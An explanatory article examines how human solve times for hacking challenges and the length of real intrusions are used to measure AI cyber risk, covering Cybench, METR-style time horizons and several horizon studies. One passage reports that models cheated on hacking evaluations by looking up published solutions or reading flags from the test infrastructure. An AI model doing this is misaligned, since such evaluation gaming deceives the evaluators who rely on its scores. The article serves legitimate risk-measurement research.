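# Human solve times for hacking challenges and the length of real intrusions as measures of AI cyber risk

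## What solve times and intrusion times measure

Researchers often describe an AI system's hacking ability by how many minutes or hours skilled people need for the problems it can solve. Security firms also use time to describe real intrusions, meaning unauthorised entries into a computer network. The hardest of the 40 professional competition puzzles in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took the first human team to solve it 24 hours and 54 minutes. By contrast, the espionage intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

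Solve time is how long a team needed to find the answer to a challenge, while intrusion time is how long an intruder went unnoticed. The typical espionage intrusion lasts nearly 120 times as long as the hardest challenge took to solve, but because the two times measure different things, that ratio doesn't show how far an AI system that had just mastered the challenge would be from carrying out the intrusion.

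### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The organisers build a deliberate weakness into a program, website or encrypted file and hide a string of text, called the flag, behind it. A competitor solves the challenge by submitting the flag. Competitions usually group challenges by the type of skill they require, such as cryptography, web security or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

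The format suits AI testing because nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. Zhang and colleagues gave each AI system a description of the goal, some files and a computer on which it could run commands. A program compared the submitted flag with the correct one and recorded a 1 if they matched and a 0 if they didn't. The researchers wrote a working solution for every challenge to make sure it could be solved.

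In a hacking challenge, someone else has picked the target and planted a weakness in it, and no defender is watching. An attacker on a real network has no assurance that there is a weakness to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a capture-the-flag challenge typically tests one skill in isolation, while real hacking can require an attacker to chain several discoveries. They argue that carefully chosen challenges can still stand in for real hacking.

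### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers first choose a target, study it and assemble their tools. They then break in, usually gaining access to one machine or one account. They spread from there to other machines and gain wider permissions until they can steal, alter or destroy what they came for. From entry onward, they also try to stay hidden and keep a way back in.

Security organisations divide this sequence in different ways. The best-known version is the seven-phase "kill chain" from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reduces the sequence to four stages. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a much more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, with 14 "tactics". The three correspond roughly as follows.

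| Stage | Hutchins and colleagues | NCSC | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Survey | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| Entry | Delivery, exploitation | Delivery, breach | Initial access, execution |
| Spreading | Part of "actions on objectives" | Part of "affect" | Privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
| Reaching the goal | Actions on objectives | Affect | Collection, exfiltration, impact |
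| Staying hidden | Installation, command and control | Part of "affect" | Persistence, defense evasion, command and control |

Hutchins and colleagues use the word "chain" because an attacker has to get through every phase to reach the objective, so a defender who blocks any one phase stops that attempt. The attacker can then try again, as persistent groups do.

An intrusion has no clear start or end, so anyone who measures its length has to decide where to begin and stop counting. According to the NCSC, the groundwork for a targeted attack can take months. An attacker who has finished may clean up and leave, or may keep an access route to use later or sell.

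### Three clocks

Labour time is the number of hours attackers spend working on an intrusion. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the intrusion's start to its end, including waiting. If an AI system does the work, its running time is a third measure. Running time depends on hardware speed and on the token budget, which is the amount of text the system may read and write in one attempt.

Security research had already separated several of these quantities. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats the attacker's effort as a compound variable that includes education, skill and resources as well as processor time, time online and working hours.

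A hypothetical case shows how much these time measures can differ. A single attacker targets and steals a company's design files, then keeps watching the network in case anything newer appears. The company discovers the intruder on day 120.

| Stage | Labour time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8 hours | 19 days |
| Entry | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Spreading | 9 hours | 14 days |
| Reaching the goal | 4 hours | 2 days |
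| Staying hidden afterwards | 2 hours | 84 days |
| Total | 24 hours | 120 days |

The attacker worked for 24 hours over a period of 2,880 hours, so elapsed time is 120 times labour time. An AI agent that did the same work six times as fast would run for four hours. That ratio is plausible. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates with new measurements, reports that agents are typically several times as fast as humans on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The 84 days of watching would remain, because their length depends on the attacker's patience and the company's inattention.

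Dwell time, the number of days between an attacker's entry and its discovery, is 100 days in this example. If the company had caught the intruder the day after the theft, dwell time would have been 17 days, but the attacker would have done at most two hours less work. Dwell time also leaves out the effort attackers put into failed attempts. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate their model with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. The defenders blocked all three, so dwell time was zero.

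A first solve time is the time the first team in a competition took to solve a given challenge. It is also an imperfect measure of labour, because it counts elapsed competition time and treats a team as one worker regardless of its size. But it is much closer to labour time than a median dwell time is.

### The time horizon

The usual AI score based on human working time is the time horizon, which is the expert time of tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Expert time is how long a skilled person needs to work on a task, either measured or estimated. The method comes from METR's study of software work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

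They assembled 170 tasks, the shortest a matter of one second and the longest around 30 hours, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock. More than 800 timed attempts came to 2,529 hours of work. The expert time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for 21 tasks without a human timing the researchers used their own estimates. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to expert time:

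P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 H − log2 t)))

Here t is the expert time for the task, H is the system's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR's version uses natural logarithms. Using base 2 instead changes only the scale of b, so that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by exp(b).

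If a system has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and b = 0.8, each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 2.2. A 6-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2.2, a 31% chance of success. A 45-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the odds rise to about 5:1, an 83% chance. An 80% chance requires odds of 4:1, which the system reaches ln 4 / 0.8, or 1.73, halvings below 3 hours, so its 80% horizon is about 54 minutes.

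The 80% horizon in this example is 3.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, so the curves of the systems they tested were flatter than this one. With b = 0.6, a system with the same 3-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes.

In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) defines an AI system's horizon as the amount of serial human labour the system can replace at a 50% success rate. A 3-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the system can work alone for 3 hours. "Serial" excludes work that people could divide among themselves. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it does not count a search through a huge pile of text as a long task either. Intrusions include work that can be divided in this way. Reading through stolen documents might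 take one person weeks, while many copies of an AI system could split up the documents and finish quickly.

The horizon estimates are also imprecise. In the same note, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Part of the imprecision comes from the data on how long tasks take people. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

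The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 because the perfect score on short tasks made the curve steeper. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

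With those cautions, the curve can show how much the result changes when someone confuses labour time with elapsed time. The invented intrusion took 24 hours of labour. If it counts as one task, the 3-hour system with b = 0.8 has about an 8% chance of completing it, or one in twelve. Entering the 120 days of elapsed time instead would give a chance of about one in 2,800.

Even with the right measure of time, an agent's estimated chance of completing the intrusion depends on what counts as a task. If the five stages are treated as separate tasks that must all succeed, the chance is about 1%. With three independent tries at each stage, it rises to 22%. A real attacker would often get several tries, but they would not be independent, and retrying would not help at a stage the agent always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that the model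 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A repeat attempt had a real chance of changing the result only on the remaining tasks.

### Two claims to test

Using a time horizon to measure cyber risk depends on two claims. The first is that AI systems fail more often at tasks that take human experts longer. This largely holds for METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success rates. On other tasks, the link can be weaker or the time horizon can be very different. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs, which should reflect the hours they take, and a model's success at them. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

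Solve times also depend on how well the person being timed knows the system. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the contractors' times were the better guide to how AI systems performed. An attacker who has just entered an unfamiliar network is in a similar position to the contractors. After three months inside, the attacker may know the network about as well as the people who run it, and may quickly finish tasks that would have taken a long time in the first week.

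The other claim is that a system able to do harder things can do more damage. This is partly true. The groups that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind are well funded and trained, run campaigns over several years, and use tools designed to defeat ordinary defences, because the economic and military secrets they want tend to sit behind such defences. But attackers can do a great deal of damage without that skill. The NCSC points out that an easily guessed password takes very little technical capability to exploit. Attackers of all levels tend to start with tools that anyone can download, which work because organisations neglect basic security. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". If that is right, an AI system with a one-hour horizon could badly harm a careless organisation, even though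 a system with a twenty-hour horizon might fail against a careful one.

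## Competition records of the first team to solve a challenge

Researchers can measure how long a hacking task takes a skilled person by recruiting professionals and timing them, but this is slow and costly. Competition records are cheaper because organisers already log when each team submits each flag, and thousands of people take part without researchers paying them. Cybench, the set of 40 professional challenges that Zhang and colleagues assembled in 2024, uses those logs to provide the best-known scale for comparing AI hacking with human solve times.

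### How Cybench built its scale

Competitions often rate difficulty with points, which the organisers assign before anyone has tried the challenge. Zhang and colleagues object that these ratings are subjective. The ratings are also hard to compare between events. Zhang and colleagues judged that a challenge with the top rating in a university-level collection was about as hard as one in their own set that took the first team 45 minutes, while the hardest in their set took more than a day. First solve time measures how long the first successful team took. Teams also have a reason to hurry, because the first to solve a challenge earns bonus points or prizes and the respect of other players.

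The researchers picked challenges whose first solve times increase by fairly even multiples, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Of the 40 challenges, 22 were first solved in an hour or less. The public Cybench leaderboard lists each AI system's percentage score and the longest first solve time among the challenges it has solved. Peters also used first solve times as human task lengths in a study of hacking horizons, which the next section covers.

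The four competitions kept different records, so "first solve time" means something slightly different in each.

| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Start of the competition | Earliest solve among eight teams that finished everything |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Release of that challenge | Automatic announcement of the first solve |
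| Glacier, 2023 | 9 | 831 | Start of the competition | Automatic announcement of the first solve |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Start of the competition, or an estimated release time | Announcement by the organisers |

The Hack The Box times are the least direct. The competition's website listed when each team solved each challenge, but not the first solve times. The researchers copied the timestamps of the eight teams that had solved everything and kept the earliest for each challenge. Another team may have solved a particular challenge sooner, which would make the recorded time too long.

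Both HKCert times are estimates. The organisers announced one of the two first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the event. A second wave of challenges had opened at the four-hour mark, and the organisers rated this challenge easy, so the researchers assumed it was part of the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If the challenge was available from the start, the first solve took more than five times as long.

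### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven of the 40 challenges had first solve times of 11 minutes or less. Between them, the models solved eight of these (73%) and none of the other 29, the quickest of which had taken the first human team 20 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven challenges (17.5% of the set). The researchers concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of how hard a challenge is for an AI agent.

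That conclusion fits the gap between 11 and 20 minutes, but below the gap, first solve time did little to predict whether models would succeed. The three short challenges that no model solved had first solve times of 4, 9 and 9 minutes, while at least one model solved each of the two 11-minute challenges. According to the paper's text, most attempts at the short challenges succeeded, but its results table shows 31 successes in 88 attempts, about 35%.

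The test conditions may also have made the gap more pronounced. Each agent could take at most 15 actions per challenge, so no model, however skilled, could solve a challenge that needed 20 separate commands. Agents also had a small token budget and could see only their last three exchanges.

In a second set of runs, the researchers broke each challenge into smaller questions and asked them in order. With that help, GPT-4o solved one challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. This was the HKCert challenge with the estimated time of 52 minutes, which the researchers caution is hard to compare with those from other events.

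### What a full score does to the scale

Those results are out of date. The top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025. When NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking alongside six others, the seven models scored between 16.7% and 73.5%.

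In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every challenge it was given on all ten attempts. Two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had scored 89% and 96%. For technical reasons, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model can solve the one that took the first team 24 hours 54 minutes. The company also found that its grading had earlier marked some correct answers as wrong, so some older scores were too low. It no longer considers the benchmark informative about leading models.

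Some of the rise could come from newer models having trained on the competitions' challenges and solutions, which were published between 2022 and 2024. Irregular keeps a separate set of challenges private for this reason. The success rate on its hard tier rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, so memorised solutions cannot explain the whole improvement.

A model with internet access can also look up a solution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 other hacking tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the flag from the test infrastructure. The rate on Cybench may be far lower. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, but adds that Anthropic reported its near-perfect score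 for Claude Opus 4.6 without such an audit.

When a model solves every task, even without cheating, the results give only a lower bound on its time horizon. The scale can't be used to compare two models that both solve everything. The leaderboard's "most difficult task solved" can never exceed 24 hours 54 minutes, however capable the model.

### The fastest of many teams

A first solve time is the minimum over everyone who tried, and a minimum falls as more people try. Suppose that solve times for a challenge are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median team needs 10 hours, and the log-spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time) is 1, so about two-thirds of teams take between 3.7 and 27 hours. The typical time of the fastest team is then

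fastest time = median × exp(−k × log-spread)

where k is how many standard deviations below the middle the fastest team can expect to be. For 100 teams k is 2.51, and for 1,000 teams it is 3.24. The fastest of 100 teams therefore needs about 49 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 just under 24, although the challenge is the same.

Cybench lists 831 teams at Glacier and 4,493 at Hack The Box. If every team at each event tried the same challenge, the fastest would need about 25 minutes at Glacier and about 16 at Hack The Box, so the challenge would look about one and a half times as hard at the smaller event.

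The little data available is consistent with a log-spread of 1. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day competition in which players attacked AI chatbots. The quickest quarter of the 217 active teams reached their first flag in half the median time or less, which is what a log-spread of 1 produces. The slower teams' times were more spread out, but they don't affect the first solve time.

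The formula also provides the best argument for using first solve times. If two challenges have the same field of teams and the same spread in log solve times, their first solve times are shorter than typical solve times by the same factor, so the order of the challenges and the ratio between their times stay the same. Within one competition, first solve time can therefore be a sound relative scale even when it is far from the time an ordinary person would need.

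First-solve times can misrank challenges when their spreads differ. If a second challenge had a median of 3 hours and a log-spread of 0.5, the fastest of 1,000 teams would need about 36 minutes, so it would rank as harder than the 10-hour challenge. Spreads are likely to be wide when a puzzle depends on one trick that a few players already know. Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, asked top human teams how they had kept pace with AI agents at a 2025 event, and the players credited long experience and familiarity with the standard techniques. In that respect, they resemble METR's staff fixing their own code more than the slower outside contractors.

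Skill affects the measured solve time even without thousands of competitors. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of 3.0 hours on one challenge and experts took 0.62 hours (37 minutes). An AI system that could only just solve that challenge would have a time horizon of three hours or 37 minutes, depending on which group's times the researchers used.

First solve times understate labour because they count a whole team as one worker. Opening all the challenges at once has the opposite effect, because the clock for each one runs while the team works on others. This is less of a problem at a large event, where somebody probably starts on every challenge straight away. It is more serious for the Hack The Box times in Cybench, which come from only eight teams, each with all the other challenges to solve too.

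### Starting the clock at first access

Competition platforms can avoid some of these problems by recording when a team first opens a challenge. Bozdemir and colleagues found that the median time to a team's first flag was 13.6 hours when measured from the start of the competition, but 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes, when measured from the moment the team first launched a challenge. The teams and flags were the same, but the first figure included the hours before players sat down to compete. Measuring from first launch also reduced the number of teams that needed more than a day from 68 to 11.

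Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used the second kind of clock. Their employer, Palisade Research, added an AI track to Hack The Box's annual competition, Cyber Apocalypse, in March 2025. The event had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams, with 18,369 players in total, or a little over two per team. Just under half of the teams (3,994) solved at least one challenge.

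Hack The Box times each participant from first access to a challenge, by downloading its files or starting its server, to submission of the flag. For each challenge, it uses the median time rather than the fastest. Petrov and Volkov applied METR's method to these times and estimated that AI agents had a 50% time horizon of about one hour.

That hour is not comparable with the 11 minutes from Cybench. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a challenge that takes the median team an hour would have a first solve time of two to three minutes if 1,000 teams competed. Most of the apparent more-than-fivefold improvement in AI between 2024 and 2025 could therefore come from the change in how human solve time was measured.

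The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon using the times of different top percentages of teams on the leaderboard, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. The text of their paper describes the headline figure as an hour of a median participant's effort, but the caption of the accompanying graph refers to the top 1% of teams.

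The estimates may have moved so little because a team's final rank reflects its work on all 62 challenges. A first solve time comes from the fastest team on one challenge, and that team's speed depends on how well the challenge happened to suit its players as well as on their general skill.

Timing from a participant's first access to a challenge is better than timing from the opening of the competition, but it has flaws. Someone who downloads every file at the outset starts the clock on every challenge at once, and the recorded times include sleep. The median also covers only people who succeeded. If nearly everyone solves an easy challenge and only the strongest teams solve a hard one, the median solver of the hard challenge is a much better hacker than the median solver of the easy one. The median time for the hard challenge will therefore be shorter than an ordinary participant would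 need, so solve times understate how much harder the hardest challenges are.

The result also depended on how well the agents suited the event. The best of the four solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th. The three that Palisade ran solved between two and five, largely because Palisade had not designed its software to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. At a smaller event a week earlier, which used only challenges that competitors could solve on their own computers, four of seven agents solved 19 of 20.

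### Solve times of more than 2,000 hours

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest human solve times in this literature. It tested language models on 70 challenges about attacking AI systems, taken from Crucible, an online platform run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. The paper reports average human solve times from half an hour to 2,439.9 hours, and an efficiency advantage for AI agents of more than 5,000 times on hard challenges.

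The average of 2,439.9 hours, taken over five people, would equal 61 working weeks of 40 hours if it measured labour. The discussion of these times does not state when the clock started or whether it paused when people stopped working, but the dates for another challenge suggest that it did not pause. That challenge first appeared at a competition in October 2024, about 35 weeks before the paper came out in June 2025, and four people had solved it in an average of 1,296.5 hours. If those were hours of labour, the solvers would have averaged 37 hours a week each on one puzzle for the whole period.

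The figures are much easier to explain as elapsed time, measured from someone's first look at a challenge until they submitted a flag, perhaps after abandoning it for months. A few such people can dominate an average over two, four or five solvers. The shorter times show the same pattern. One challenge that 82% of its users solved has an average human time of 41.6 hours, while the models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Dividing the human time by the model time compares elapsed calendar time with running time.

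Treating these hours as expert time would produce absurdly long time horizons. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each solved the 1,296.5-hour challenge in one of ten attempts, which would count as occasional success at more than seven months of full-time work.

AIRTBench offers some support for the idea that AI struggles with what people find hard. Averaged over all models, success fell from 31.7% on challenges the platform rates as easy to 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. Human solve times are a rougher guide to AI success. No model solved one challenge with an average human time of 49.9 hours, while six models solved another that averaged 201.9 hours. In this case, difficulty ratings from organisers, which Cybench set out to replace, may be more useful than solve times.

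### Challenges that are hard for people and hard for AI

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents the same 17 new challenges. The human teams competed on a university campus for 24 hours. The researchers ran each of four agent programs with three Claude models and allowed every combination up to three attempts per challenge. They report that challenges that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for AI, and vice versa.

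Several results support this. On one cryptography challenge, 63% of human teams found the solution, but only 33% of the agent combinations did. On one web challenge, 5% of human teams and 33% of agents succeeded. On a third challenge, which depended on logic, 44% of human teams and 92% of agents succeeded.

The order of difficulty for human teams and agents is more similar than these cases suggest. Ranking all 17 challenges by the share of human teams and the share of agents that solved them gives a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of that comes from five challenges that no agent solved, three of which no human team solved either. Among the remaining twelve, the correlation is about 0.67. This moderately supports the first claim from the previous section, that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The evidence is indirect because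 the study compares how many teams solved each challenge, not how long they took.

The exceptions fit a pattern in which agents did best where they could write a program, run it and read off the answer, and worst where a challenge needed many different tools or long interaction with a changing system. One agent worked out a sensible approach to a challenge whose program opened a graphical window, but its computer was text-only, and it used up its budget trying to make the window appear. It found the flag after a person steered it towards a different approach and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. With occasional human help of this sort, it solved two of the five challenges it had failed alone, which would have raised its score from second place to first among the human teams.

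A human solve time would not have predicted that failure, since most people would barely notice opening a window. For the same reason, an agent with better tools can improve a lot on such challenges without getting better at hacking.

However, the human scores in this study partly reflect work by AI. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant, and many teams handed it whole challenges as the competition went on. The two rankings may therefore agree partly because similar models contributed to both.

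The same problem now affects competition records in general. At the Hack The Box event where four agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, one agent solved a challenge before any other competitor, four minutes ahead of a human team, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI help were faster in more recent Hack The Box tests, although the top human team solved more challenges. Cybench's records date from 2022 to 2024, when it was reasonable to assume that the first solver was human. Researchers extending the scale with harder challenges from 2026 would have to check whether a human solved each one first.

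## Timed experts and the growth of AI hacking horizons

To measure a time horizon, researchers need tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours, and a human time for each. Competition records provide human times for only a small share of the hacking tasks given to AI systems, but three studies published between July 2025 and May 2026 tracked how hacking horizons grew from model to model. Their growth rates for recent models are fairly close, but their horizons differ widely, largely because the researchers based their human times on different people.

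### A six-minute horizon in July 2025

The earliest study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), was a software engineer's hobby project. It applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets. Two sets together contain 362 short command-line tasks, which take a person between one second and four minutes. The other three contain 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for school students, 50 from a university competition and the 40 in Cybench.

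Only Cybench came with recorded human times, which were first solve times. Peters did some of the shortest tasks by hand and estimated the rest. For the longer sets, he estimated times for a few tasks himself, had an AI model extend the estimates to more tasks, reviewed the results and repeated the process. He used Cybench challenges as reference points for the school and university challenges, so first solve times also shaped those estimates. Peters had hoped to use submission logs from old competitions, but most of the websites were gone or inaccessible. He is not a security professional, and he relied heavily on the AI's estimates for the longest tasks.

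Each model had one attempt at each task, with up to 15 actions on the school challenges and 25 on the harder ones. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every five months since 2019.

Each model had one attempt per task, and few tasks were longer than ten minutes, so a few lucky successes could change a model's position. OpenAI's o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3, and Peters thinks this was most likely due to chance.

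The growth rate is less certain than the six-minute figure because it depends on very weak early models. Peters gave the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-3, a score of zero on all the capture-the-flag challenges without running them. GPT-2 came out 67 months before the newest model in the study. If the horizon doubled every five months over that period to reach six minutes, GPT-2's horizon was about three hundredths of a second. The shortest tasks in the study take a person about a second, so Peters could not measure the early end of the trend.

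### Six minutes and one hour in the same year

Palisade Research's spring 2025 estimate, described in the previous section, was about one hour, ten times as long. Both estimates can be right because they use different measures of human solve time and come from tests with different rules.

Palisade used the median time of participants who solved a challenge, while Peters used the times of the fastest teams. If solve times have the log-spread of 1 assumed earlier, the fastest of about 60 teams takes a tenth of the median time, and Cybench's competitions were much larger. This difference could therefore account for the whole gap, although only 40 of Peters's tasks had actual first solve times. When a reader raised this point, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the short horizon.

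The limits on the models also shortened the measured horizon. An agent failed when it ran out of actions, as in the original Cybench tests. In a live competition, an agent can usually keep working until the event closes, and it can start again after a failed approach.

A system's horizon depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A system that has three independent attempts and needs one success has a 50% chance of solving a task that it would solve 21% of the time in a single attempt. On the curves from the first section (b between 0.6 and 0.8), those tasks are three to five times longer than the system's single-attempt horizon, so a six-minute horizon would become 19 to 28 minutes. The true gain is smaller because real attempts are not independent.

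### Ten professionals and 291 tasks

By November 2025 Peters was extending the work with Jack Payne. Peters listed the first study's main weaknesses, including that all its long tasks were competition puzzles. The new plan added two sets of tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, several attempts per task, and time estimates from a paid professional. The project led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* in 2026.

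The study used 291 tasks from seven sets, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate. Clark quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two leading models were above both trend lines.

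Most of the human times are probably still estimates. In a funding report on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* page, Peters puts the cost of the expert participants at about $10,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would buy about 100 hours, too few to time people on all 291 tasks, many of which take several hours.

The professionals' involvement still changed the human scale greatly. The Lyptus column in this table comes from a summary of the study, agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

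| Task set | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (school) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (professional) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
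| CVE-Bench (real vulnerabilities) | Not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym (real vulnerabilities) | Not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Lyptus used fewer tasks, so some of the shortest and longest may have dropped out. Even so, the shortest times in the three capture-the-flag sets are about 18 to 27 times longer than before. A model that solved the same challenges would get a longer horizon on the new scale.

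Reading the two studies as one series would therefore be a mistake. The best horizon rose from six minutes to 3.2 hours, a factor of 32, between models released about eight months apart. If all of that were progress, the horizon would have doubled every 1.6 months. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would multiply the horizon by only 2.6. The remaining factor of 12 would come from differences in human times, budgets and tasks. Working back from 3.2 hours at the same rate gives a horizon of a little over an hour in mid-2025, close to Palisade's estimate.

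The human times assigned to challenges can also change the doubling time. If they were all too short by the same factor, the horizon would be too short by that factor, but the doubling time would be unaffected. But Peters's longest time for a Cybench challenge is 750 times the shortest, while Lyptus's longest is only about 10 times the shortest. A model that advanced from the easiest challenge to the hardest would therefore gain 9.6 doublings on Peters's scale and 3.3 on Lyptus's. The wider range makes the same improvement look faster, which may help explain why Peters found a doubling time of five months since 2019 and Lyptus found one of nearly ten. The similarity between Peters's five months and Lyptus's 5.7 is partly a coincidence, since the two figures cover different years.

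Lyptus also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leaders, or about one doubling of the horizon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a similar gap on its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for recent open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At these growth rates, an open-weight model that far behind has between a third and a little over half of the leading horizon.

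### What a larger token budget adds

Lyptus normally gave models two million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That 3.4-fold increase equals ten months of progress if horizons are doubling every 5.7 months. The researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

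Part of that gain may come from having another attempt. According to the agentlab-fun.pages.dev summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and kept its earlier successes. If the extra tokens made no difference and the second attempt were independent of the first, the horizon would still rise from 3.1 hours to between 6.6 and 8.6, using the same curves as before. The real effect of a retry is smaller, because a model always fails many of the tasks. Separating that effect from the effect of the budget would require also rerunning the failures with two million tokens.

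The longest task in the summary's list takes 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation. It is the task length at which the fitted curve would fall to 50% if it kept the same shape beyond 6.8 hours.

A model with a horizon of 10.5 hours on separate tasks may still be unable to run a ten-hour operation. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3 Codex performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the company's longer attack scenarios. Its performance fell when the work required coordination over a long period or decisions under time pressure.

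The token budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of a large one. A low limit therefore understates a newer model's ability more than an older one's, which can make progress look slower than it is. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks and thinks results would probably improve with more.

### The UK institute's estimates

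AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, has the best human times of the three studies. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained hacking problems, and experts estimated the times for the rest. The suite has 96 tasks at four difficulty levels, from problems for technical people with little security knowledge to ones that typically need more than ten years' experience.

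The institute requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the autumn of 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks also applies here, the model's 50% horizon would be about one to one and a half hours.

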